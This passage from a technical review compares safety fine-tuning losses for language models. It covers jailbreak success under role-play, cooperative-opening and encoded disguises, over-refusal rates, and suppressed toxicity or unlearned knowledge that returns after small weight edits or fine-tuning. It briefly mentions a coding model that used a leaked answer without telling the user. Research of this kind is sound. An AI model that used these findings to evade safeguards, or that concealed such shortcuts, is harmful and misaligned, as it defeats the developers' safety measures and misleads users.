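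The formulas match the results less closely at the lower learning rate, where Jain and colleagues also used smaller values of γ. With those values, DPO should keep about 1.4% of its weight and unlearning about 1.1%, yet unlearning still did better. The formulas explain why SFT came last but not why unlearning beat DPO. Because γ changed along with the learning rate, we also can't attribute the whole difference between the two settings to the learning rate.

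The training data may also explain SFT's poor result. For an unsafe request, SFT's examples contain only null tokens, so the model never sees a partly written harmful answer. DPO and unlearning train on the complete harmful answer and lower the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the compliance column measures how readily a model continues a harmful answer, SFT did badly on a situation missing from its data, and no weight formula would have helped.

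One intervention by Jain and colleagues helps to separate the explanations. They took the weight change ΔW that SFT had produced and moved the model further in the same direction. The extrapolated model resisted disguised unsafe requests substantially better and still carried out safe ones. Because the intervention added no data, at least part of SFT's deficit came from moving the weights too little in that direction. Saturation predicts this, because the gradient becomes too small to move the weights further.

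Saturation can't explain the results for mixed text and unfamiliar tasks, because compliance on both was at least 92% under every loss, including unlearning, whose weight never falls below γ. The training data contained no disguised requests, so any protection against them had to carry over from the plain ones. Some protection did carry over to mixed tasks, and there the losses differed clearly. They hardly differed on disguised requests that the model treated as safe.

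### Three training methods in larger models

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports a similar comparison in real language, with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained one copy of each base model with ordinary SFT, one with Ra-SFT and one with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). In Ra-SFT, the target text begins with reasoning about whether the request is harmful. ORPO adds to the SFT loss a term that favours the preferred response over the rejected one.

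Each model received 2,000 varied disguised requests from the WildJailbreak data set and 420 requests from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT requests fell into seven classes of 60, one of them undisguised. An automatic judge decided whether each reply was harmful. The measure of excessive caution was the number of refusals on 250 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Training | Harmful replies, varied disguises | Harmful replies, seven classes | Refusals of harmless prompts |
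| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
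| | Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO left the fewest harmful replies in every model. The ORPO models also refused fewer harmless prompts than the SFT models did, so they didn't produce fewer harmful replies simply by refusing more of everything.

The weight formulas don't predict such a large advantage. ORPO has no reference model, so with two possible responses its extra term gives roughly the same kind of weight as SFT. With that term written in log-probabilities and multiplied by λ, the total weight is (1 + λ)p, which still falls to zero as the failure becomes rare. The extra term matters more when there are many possible responses, because it penalises the harmful one directly. For the earlier policy, which gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the training refusal 20% of the time, ORPO with λ = 0.1 pushes the harmful answer down about one and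 a half times as hard as SFT. That gain is modest compared with the fall from 44.2% to 3.4% in Gemma.

Differences in the data may account for much of the rest. The study describes its data as matched, but ORPO was trained on a different set from SFT and Ra-SFT. Those two used the same 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them general and 4,000 from BeaverTails. ORPO needs preference pairs, so the researchers built a set of 11,179 from BeaverTails, apparently without the general prompts. ORPO therefore had nearly three times as many safety examples.

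The missing general prompts may also have made the ORPO models less capable. On 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, where guessing would score 25%. A less capable model may give useless answers to harmful requests, which the judge will count as safe.

SFT and Ra-SFT make a fairer comparison because they use the same prompts and cross-entropy loss and differ only in the target text. In the seven classes, the added reasoning cut harmful replies from 34.3% to 6.7% in Llama and from 31.0% to 7.9% in Gemma, which is most of the improvement that ORPO achieved. It made little difference on the varied disguises. The target text can therefore matter as much as the loss, at least for some disguises.

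Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, give another reason not to treat preference losses as a single group. They fine-tuned chat models on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and law and measured how much this weakened the models' existing safeguards. After they trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on mathematics problems, disguised attacks succeeded on average 8.5% of the time with SFT, 9.1% with DPO and 6.8% with ORPO, with a margin of error of a little over one point. DPO thus did no better than SFT, even though the rejected responses for both DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones.

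On the other three data sets, all six losses that Vennemeyer and colleagues tried averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, a spread well within the margin of error. These averages don't show the effect of training length. The losses were about equally robust with 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training data, but they diverged with 200,000 to 400,000, and SFT and DPO deteriorated fastest.

### What sixty requests per class can show

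The results for each type of disguise in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* suggest that each training method left the models vulnerable to different disguises. After SFT, the Llama model gave harmful replies to 65% of role-play requests, 57% of requests that pressed it to begin cooperatively, and roughly 20% to 30% of requests using the other disguises. Ra-SFT reduced the two highest rates to between 10% and 17%, and ORPO blocked nearly all the requests. Gemma's rates after SFT were similar, at 50% to 60% for these kinds of framing. After Ra-SFT, it still gave harmful replies to about 20% of requests that demanded a cooperative opening or the style of an encyclopaedia. After ORPO, it gave no harmful replies to any type of request.

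Qwen's weakness was encoded or misspelt text. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful replies to over 70% of such requests, and some of these attacks still worked after every kind of training. After ORPO, it gave harmful replies to 11 of the 60 requests (18.3%) in one of these encodings, which made up about two thirds of all its harmful replies across the seven classes.

With 60 requests per class, the gap between 65% and 17% is far too large to be chance. We can learn little from smaller gaps. Six failures in 60 and ten in 60 could easily come from models with the same true failure rate, and 11 in 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 30%. A class with no failures may still have a true rate of around 5%. The researchers call the class results preliminary. They also ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice with the same settings, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to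 compliance, so some of the variation isn't due to the choice of requests.

Results on the seven fixed classes also overstate ORPO's reliability. The Llama ORPO model failed on about 5 of the 420 requests in those classes, but on about 436 of the 2,000 varied disguises. The Gemma ORPO model failed on none of the 420 and about 68 of the 2,000.

The study links the success of framing on Llama and encoding on Qwen to differences in the models' internal structure. After SFT, refusal in Llama depended heavily on attention heads, which move information between tokens and may be sensitive to wording. In Qwen, refusal depended mainly on MLP layers under all three methods. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on three models with one training run per method, and Qwen was already weak against encoded text before any safety training.

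Differences between base models seriously complicate all such comparisons. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 one-billion-parameter base models the same safety training, SFT followed by DPO. The base models came from 25 pre-training data sets, with three runs differing only in random seed for each. They then repeated the safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models, and measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised requests.

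Two models from the same pre-training run had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates across requests. For models from two pre-training runs that used the same data but different seeds, the correlation was 0.811. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the random seed used for safety training, but in 27% of pairs with different pre-training seeds.

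If researchers apply several losses to the same base model, the random order of the training examples probably won't cause large differences in which disguises work. But a loss that fails on certain classes of disguised requests in one Llama model may fail on different classes in another, even if both models had the same pre-training data. To identify each loss's weaknesses reliably, researchers would need to test it on models from several pre-training runs.

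Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in overall failure rate between models to the pre-training data, 32% to the particular pre-training run and 19% to the safety training's seed, although all three estimates are very uncertain. So a small difference in overall rates between two losses could come from the order of the training examples.

### What DPO changes when it reduces toxicity

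A failure rate can fall because the model has lost the ability to produce the failure or because it uses that ability less often. The most detailed evidence comes from research on toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. On 1,199 prompts chosen because they provoke extremely toxic replies, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

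In one study, certain vectors in the model's MLP layers made toxic words more likely whenever the model activated them. After DPO, the model activated these vectors less strongly, although the vectors themselves and nearly every other parameter were practically unchanged. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift that kept the model's internal state away from the regions that trigger the toxic vectors.

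Lee and colleagues then made a small edit to the weights that trigger seven of the toxic vectors, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. The edit did not make the text less fluent. DPO had therefore made toxic text less likely without removing the model's ability to produce it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the ability survives but explain differently how DPO suppresses it. They trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same pairs. In each original model, they then changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their activity to its level after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma, which suggests that DPO does not work mainly by quietening these neurons.

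The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from very small changes in a huge number of neurons. DPO slightly lowered the activity of many neurons that push the model towards toxic language and slightly raised the activity of many that push it away. Copying all the changes that reduced toxicity brought the toxicity score close to DPO's in Llama and Gemma, and below it in the other two models. Just under half of all neurons changed in ways that increased toxicity, so the improvement was the net result of large opposing effects.

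Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked", and that small disturbances almost anywhere in the network might bring them back. Their method treats toxicity as a single direction inside the model. When they tried several directions for GPT-2, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the division of neurons into groups is a simplification.

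Two other papers report similar results. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO and negative preference optimization with a method designed to erase toxic content from the model's internal representations. The first two made weak changes spread over many tokens and layers, while the erasure method made strong changes concentrated on the toxic tokens in the later layers. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), DPO also cut the share of toxic outputs by about half, from 0.23 to 0.11.

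Lee and Yang suspect that the changes are small because DPO compares the policy with a reference model and so discourages large departures from it. Without an SFT model trained on the same text, it's hard to tell whether the reference model is the cause. Jain and colleagues also found small changes under SFT, which has no reference model, and this suggests that the reference model is at most part of the reason.

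The training pairs may also explain why so much toxicity remained. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred response was GPT-2's most likely continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation that a toxicity detector had steered toward toxic text. The two responses are easy to tell apart, and GPT-2's loss on held-out pairs stopped improving after about 6,000 of the 24,576 training pairs. The test prompts were much more provocative than anything in the training set. DPO had probably stopped learning much from the Wikipedia pairs, in which case more training on them would have done little to reduce toxicity on the test prompts.

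## Training against bad responses with unlikelihood and unlearning losses

Developers can often collect bad responses more easily than write good ones, since they only need to sample from the model and mark what went wrong. Unlikelihood and unlearning losses use those responses directly. Researchers first tried the unlikelihood loss on repetition in language models' output, a fault that does little harm but is easy to count.

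### Repetition in Wikipedia text

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a 16-layer transformer on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. After ordinary cross-entropy training, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

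The unlikelihood loss was used in two ways. During main training, it penalised every word that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. In a separate fine-tuning stage of 1,500 updates, the model wrote its own 100-word continuations in about half the updates, and the loss penalised only the words in those continuations that belonged to a repeated sequence.

| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences | Predictions that repeat a recent word |
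| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 44.2% | 62.7% |
| Penalty on all earlier words | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Penalty on repeated sequences | 13.7% | 60.9% |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 55.9% |
| Human text | 0.6% | 48.7% |

With beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once, using both penalties cut duplicates from 52.3% to 1.3%. The model predicted the next word as accurately as before, and crowdworkers found its continuations more natural than the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

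Repeated phrases nearly disappeared, but single-word repeats fell only about halfway to the human rate. This is probably because a repeated phrase is nearly always a mistake, whereas human writers reuse a recent word about half the time. A penalty on all earlier words therefore works against cross-entropy, which raises the probability of those same words wherever they are correct.

Penalising many words at once can also make some of them more likely. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that the token-level loss can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens and doesn't reliably lower every token it penalises. Suppose two penalised words have probabilities of 60% and 10%. One step at a learning rate of 1 lowers the first word's logit by 0.53 but raises the second's by 0.05, because penalising the first word raises the second's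 logit by more than the second's own penalty lowers it.

### Copying, overused words and contradictions in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied unlikelihood loss to chat models they had pre-trained on Reddit discussions. To reduce copying and repetition, they penalised tokens in repeated sequences. To reduce the overuse of some words, they penalised each word according to how much more often the model used it than humans did.

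| Measure | Before | After | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition within long answers | 61.7% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Copying from the supplied context | 44.1% | 22.9% | 16.0% |
| Share of the most frequent words | 49.1% | 39.9% | 40.0% |
| Share of the rarest words | 6.8% | 7.3% | 10.0% |

In the model that copied less, repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. For vocabulary, the strongest penalty brought frequent words down to the human level, but most of the freed probability went to words of medium frequency, whose share rose from 28.2% to 33.9%, above the human 30.0%. The rarest words hardly gained. The squeezing effect would predict this, because it favours words that are already likely.

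Contradictions were a harder test, because a sentence like "I love running" is wrong only if the speaker has said the opposite. Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs of sentences and penalised every token of a contradicting sentence. They then checked whether the model gave acceptable sentences a higher probability than contradicting ones.

After unlikelihood training, the model gave a neutral continuation a higher probability than a contradiction 78% of the time when the context was a single sentence, up from 18%. In full dialogues, the figure rose from 36.8% to 69.8%. The perplexity of contradictions, which is higher for less probable text, rose about twentyfold with single-sentence contexts but only from 35.9 to 63.5 in full dialogues. The training made a much smaller difference when the conflicting statement was somewhere in a longer conversation. Both tests scored ready-made sentences,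 so they don't measure how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies.

### Why one loss stops and the other does not

Unlikelihood gives a bad response of probability p a weight of p, while gradient ascent gives it a weight of 1 − p. To compare them over several steps, we return to the toy model with two responses and start the bad response at 90%, so that its logit exceeds the good one's by 2.20. At a learning rate of 1, each step lowers the bad logit and raises the good one by the weight, so the gap shrinks by twice the weight.

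Unlikelihood starts with a weight of 0.90, and its first step reduces the gap to 0.40 and the probability to 60%. The second step has a weight of 0.60 and reduces the probability to 31%, and the third reduces it to 19%. Gradient ascent starts with a weight of only 0.10, and its first three steps reduce the probability to 88%, 85% and 81%.

| Step | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent |
| --- | --- | --- |
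| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 31% | 85% |
| 4 | 14% | 75% |
| 6 | 9.0% | 47% |
| 8 | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 0.14% |
| 20 | 2.6% | about 3 in a trillion |

By step 10, unlikelihood has a weight of 0.05, and ten more steps only halve the probability. Gradient ascent has a weight of 0.999 by then, and every further step divides the probability by about 7.4 for as long as training continues.

Unlike the toy model, a language model has other abilities that the training can damage. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this damage catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark of question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 and then tried to make it forget some. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen those authors, so they compared each result with a model trained only on the rest.

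When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to this ideal at the sixth step and then rapidly got worse. The model's general ability also collapsed, and it produced gibberish. Developers could stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping point.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO with the preferred response left out. For a bad response with probability π under the policy and π₀ under the reference model, the loss is

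(2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by an adaptive weight:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

At the start of training, π equals π₀ and W is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. W then falls towards zero as the response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the toy example with β = 0.1, NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent for the first six steps. By step 20, W has fallen to 0.34, and the bad response has a probability of about one in nine million.

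Because W measures change from the starting point, NPO can act on a rare failure once someone has found an example of it. A bad response with an initial probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.99 under NPO, compared with 0.01 under unlikelihood.

NPO saturates sooner on longer responses. With β = 0.1, the weight W falls to 0.22 once a response is a billion times less likely than before. A 100-token response reaches that point when each token has lost only about 19% of its probability, so a long bad answer can lose most of its weight in the loss while each of its tokens is still fairly likely. Later variants mostly change this weighting. According to *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), SimNPO smooths NPO's weights, and weighted gradient ascent sets a weight for each token.

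Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance between the current and initial parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Under NPO, doubling the distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The proof covers a two-class logistic model with nearly unrelated examples, and the parameters still drift without limit. It explains why NPO collapses later than gradient ascent, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model won't collapse.

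The TOFU results match the theory. Zhang and colleagues counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one at the 5% level. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with an added cross-entropy term on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a larger weight on that term, the method passed even at 90%.

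The added term also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong replies, like a model never trained on the authors it is asked about. Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to give that reply to common-sense questions too.

### Suppressed content that comes back

A model can retain content even after training has made it improbable. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten material after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it, and attributes this to syntax. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* proposes instead that training on a related topic also raises the probability of the suppressed knowledge because the two have similar gradients. That account covers gradient ascent and NPO, but only for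 knowledge acquired during fine-tuning, and much of the dangerous knowledge that developers want to suppress comes from pre-training.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes part of the problem to "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to keep the target knowledge out of the model's output without erasing it. Similarly, DPO suppressed toxic language, but a small edit to the weights restored it. We would expect this from a loss that saturates on output probabilities, because once the model stops producing the text, almost no gradient remains to change the underlying knowledge.

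Gradient ascent can fail to make a model forget a bad response, even though its training signal doesn't fade as the response becomes less likely. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a proof that gradient ascent systematically fails to achieve forgetting in networks with more parameters than they need. It also warns that apparent success with gradient ascent or NPO may only be a shift of probability to other outputs. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), treats suppression as the more pragmatic goal because full removal is hard to guarantee.

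Suppression may be enough for a developer who controls the model, if it is easy to renew. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tests a simple way to renew it. After someone fine-tunes the original model, the developer adds back the weight change that unlearning had produced. This worked better with the paper's own unlearning method than with the other methods tested. It offers no protection once the weights are public, since users can fine-tune the model and skip this step.

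### The negative half of DPO

Wang and colleagues found that the positive and negative halves of DPO's gradient swap roles during training. They then tested whether each half is needed when it seems to be working against the model's eventual answers. In one test, they trained with only the positive half during the early phase, up to step 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. In the other, they took a standard DPO model at step 180 and continued training with only the negative half. Both changes lowered the win rate, or how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the SFT model.

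Wang and colleagues infer that negative training limits how strongly the model moves towards the preferred responses early on, and that positive training limits the effect of negative training later. They did not test removing the negative half of DPO late in training, so the experiment can't show how much DPO depends on it at that stage.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the schedule selected for the paper's improved method used only the positive half for the first 100 steps, shifted gradually to the negative half, and used only the negative half from step 200. This schedule beat standard DPO even though it is close to performing both removals in one run, which complicates the interpretation. Other schedules of the same kind reached win rates of 83.6% to 87.9%, against 72.1% for standard DPO.

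When the schedule switched one half off, it doubled the other, but the removal tests left the remaining half unchanged, so some of the lost win rate may reflect weaker training. Negative training seems to help DPO, but it can start after the model has learned from the preferred responses. The judge compared general helpfulness, so the same timing may not suit safety data, where lowering the probability of rejected responses can even make a model refuse less.

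### Failures that a developer can mark token by token

Invented software packages are a good target for a negative loss. Models sometimes generate instructions to install a package that does not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. A lookup in the package index identifies the exact tokens to penalize.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) compared several losses on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, using prompts chosen because they often produce invented names. The paper's own method applies NPO to the invented names and cross-entropy to the valid ones.

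| Training | Invented package names | Average coding score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1% |
| NPO on invented names, cross-entropy on valid ones | 2.6% | 68.6% |

Gradient ascent beat plain NPO here and caused no collapse, so it can be stable when applied to a few well-chosen tokens. The combined method did best because its two parts complement each other. With either part removed, the rate was about 12%. Spracklen and colleagues also had to apply cross-entropy to the surrounding tokens, because an early version without it severely damaged the model's coding ability.

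The training prompts mattered as much as the loss. The rate on reworded prompts was 12.7% after training on the original wordings alone, and 3.9% when the researchers kept rewording the prompts during training. But all the test prompts were variants of the 20 training prompts, so the method may do less well on unrelated tasks.

Labels on whole responses can work too, at least for obvious failures. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a 400-million-parameter chat model on toxic and safe messages in *The CRINGE Loss*. Unlikelihood training raised the share of safe replies to toxic prompts from 59.4% to 86.7%. The CRINGE loss raised it to 94.5% by comparing each token in a toxic message with a likely alternative drawn from the model's predictions.

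The CRINGE loss compares the bad token with an alternative, which keeps the weight on the bad token larger for longer. If the bad token has a probability of 2% and the alternative 10%, unlikelihood gives the bad token a weight of 0.02, while the CRINGE loss gives it 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 0.17. Further rounds of training on the model's own replies raised the share of safe replies to 99.9%, but the same classifier labelled those replies and scored the final test, which probably inflates the result.

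These losses are poorly suited to subtle failures. Unlikelihood training has to penalize a whole response token by token, because if p were the probability of a long response, it would be so small that −log(1 − p) would have almost no gradient. The loss then gives the most weight to the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. In a misleading sentence, a predictable "the" with 95% probability gets 19 times the weight of a false figure with 5% probability. Gradient ascent and NPO put more weight on the false figure, but they still lower the probability of every harmless token around it. Spracklen and colleagues accordingly say that their method can't handle errors spread across a clause.

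How often a failure occurs also matters, especially for unlikelihood training. Repetition was an ideal target because the model produced it constantly, so every batch of samples contained large weights and fresh examples. A failure that appears once in 10,000 replies provides neither the large weights nor the regular supply of new examples.

A loss that only lowers the probability of given tokens can't directly teach a model to add something it left out. For example, when a coding model uses a leaked answer without telling the user, the fault is the missing disclosure, so there are no tokens to mark as bad.

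## A preference-trained model that stopped refusing

DPO can worsen the failure it is meant to correct, even though each training pair contains both a bad response and a good one to replace it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The researchers did not try to keep the models helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

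### Most of the pairs held two refusals

The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe prompts, of which about 370 ended up in the training set. For each prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the winner. (Picking it at random gave similar results.)

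Both models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama wrote an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, although it had refused in both responses in the pair for that prompt. In the preferred response it declined to write the email, and in the rejected one it declined to help with a pyramid scheme. Both responses ended with the same offer to help with something else.

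Both responses in this pair were refusals, so the model could not learn from it whether to refuse. DPO still gave the pair the same initial weight as any other, and with β at 0.1 that weight falls slowly. Pairs of refusals therefore received more than 70% of the data set's initial weight. RLHF would have given them very little weight if the reward model scored the two refusals in each pair about equally.

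The damage here came from a loss that had not saturated on prompts the model could already handle, although saturation can also cause problems by leaving a failure undertrained. The damage came quickly, since one pass through the data takes only about 12 updates at 32 pairs per update. Razin and colleagues had chosen the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss by the end of training, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

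### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

The preferred refusals became much less likely during training. Their average log-probability fell by 48 in Llama and 59 in Gemma, even as the loss improved. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It can happen under DPO because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and that gap also grows when both fall but the rejected one falls further.

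The researchers reproduced the effect with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement, such as one supporting the view that the ends justify the means. After a short round of SFT on suitable answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps, then repeated this with different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell at one stage from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

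The cause is how the model computes its logits. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. It also has a list of the same length, the unembedding, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden embedding and that token's unembedding. To favour "No" over "Never", a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus the unembedding of "Never". This changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a nonzero dot product with that difference.

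Suppose each list contains only one number, which measures agreement, and the unembeddings are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is then −1 − (−2) = +1, so training moves the hidden embedding towards agreement. If the embedding moves by 1, the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, while "No" falls by 1 and "Never" falls by 2.

| Movement of the hidden embedding | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Ratio of "No" to "Never" |
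| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 68% | 2.9% | 29% | 23 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.4% | 76% | 63 |

The loss falls with each row because "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but by the last row the model usually answers "Yes".

Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the difference between two unembeddings can also point in directions unrelated to either word's basic meaning. Razin and colleagues split each difference into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part at right angles to it. The second part was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 0.16 and 3.14, so nearly all of the movement was in directions that don't make "No" more likely.

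DPO also changes the unembeddings, and that change by itself favours the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding can't change, a one-token preferred response never loses probability when the model trains on that pair alone. Displacement in this setting therefore happens only if the hidden embedding of the prompt changes.

The move to the opposite meaning was often temporary. After 5 steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average in OLMo's eight stable runs. By step 25, a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers. In Gemma, words of agreement reached the top three in only a few of ten runs. Without the initial SFT, a token of opposite meaning was a notable gainer in only one of the six combinations. A short training run might stop while the wrong answer is still ahead, but the learning rates differed too much for us to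 compare the 5 steps here with the 12 updates on SORRY-Bench.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the unembeddings. The model computes one before each token of a response. Let a be the sum of these embeddings over the preferred response and b the sum over the rejected one:

a = Σₖ h(prompt, first k − 1 tokens of the preferred response)

b = Σₖ h(prompt, first k − 1 tokens of the rejected response)

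The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = a · b − ‖a‖²

The term ‖a‖² approximates how much the preferred response gains when training pushes it up, and a · b approximates how much it loses when training pushes the rejected response down. The score is −‖a‖² if the two sums are unrelated (a · b = 0) and zero if they are identical. It can be positive if b is longer than a. Higher scores predict more displacement.

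The derivation makes strong simplifications. It treats every hidden embedding as a parameter that can change separately, and it describes only the immediate effect of a training step. It also replaces a set of coefficients with 1, although up to 31% of them were negative in the models and data sets that Razin and colleagues checked.

The CHES score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked preference pairs from two general data sets by CHES and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by displacement in every model tested. Preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost much of it in the highest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement, did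 not predict it.

CHES scores partly depend on response length. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response usually means a larger a · b, the dot product of the two responses' summed embeddings. One of the lowest-scoring pairs contained a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token reply with no recipe. For the SORRY-Bench data, Razin and colleagues therefore divided each response's summed embeddings by its length. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals then tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

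Razin and colleagues also trained models on only the pairs with two refusals, and on only those with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, by about as much as with the full data. The drop after training on non-refusals is harder to explain, because if training takes probability away from a harmful answer, refusals should be as likely to gain it as other harmful answers. CHES predicts how much probability the preferred response will lose, but not which responses will gain it. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to describe in general for long responses.

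### The squeezing effect

The softmax function is part of the explanation. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examine what happens when training lowers the log-probability of one response, as DPO does to the rejected response. At a learning rate of 1, the step lowers the rejected response's logit by one minus its probability. It raises each other response's logit by that response's probability, so the most likely of the other responses gets the biggest increase.

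Suppose a policy has four possible responses, A to D. The table compares the effect of one step against D, a very unlikely response, with the effect of one step against B.

| Response | Before | After a step against D | After a step against B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The step against D raised A's probability by more than ten percentage points, although D had only one point to lose. Nearly all of A's gain came from B and C, which the step didn't target. The step against B also raised A's probability, but most of that gain came from B itself. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected response always loses probability and that the most likely of the other responses always gains. The remaining responses usually lose probability, especially when the distribution is sharply peaked and the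 rejected response was already improbable.

The unlikelihood loss largely avoids this problem with rare responses. It multiplies the same push by p/(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for D, whereas DPO's weight has no such factor.

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which can cancel the squeezing. If the two responses are single tokens that follow the same text, the effects on all the other logits cancel exactly. Once two longer responses diverge, however, their later tokens follow different text, so the upward push acts on one set of predictions and the downward push on another. Ren and Sutherland analyse only the downward push and leave the interaction for later work.

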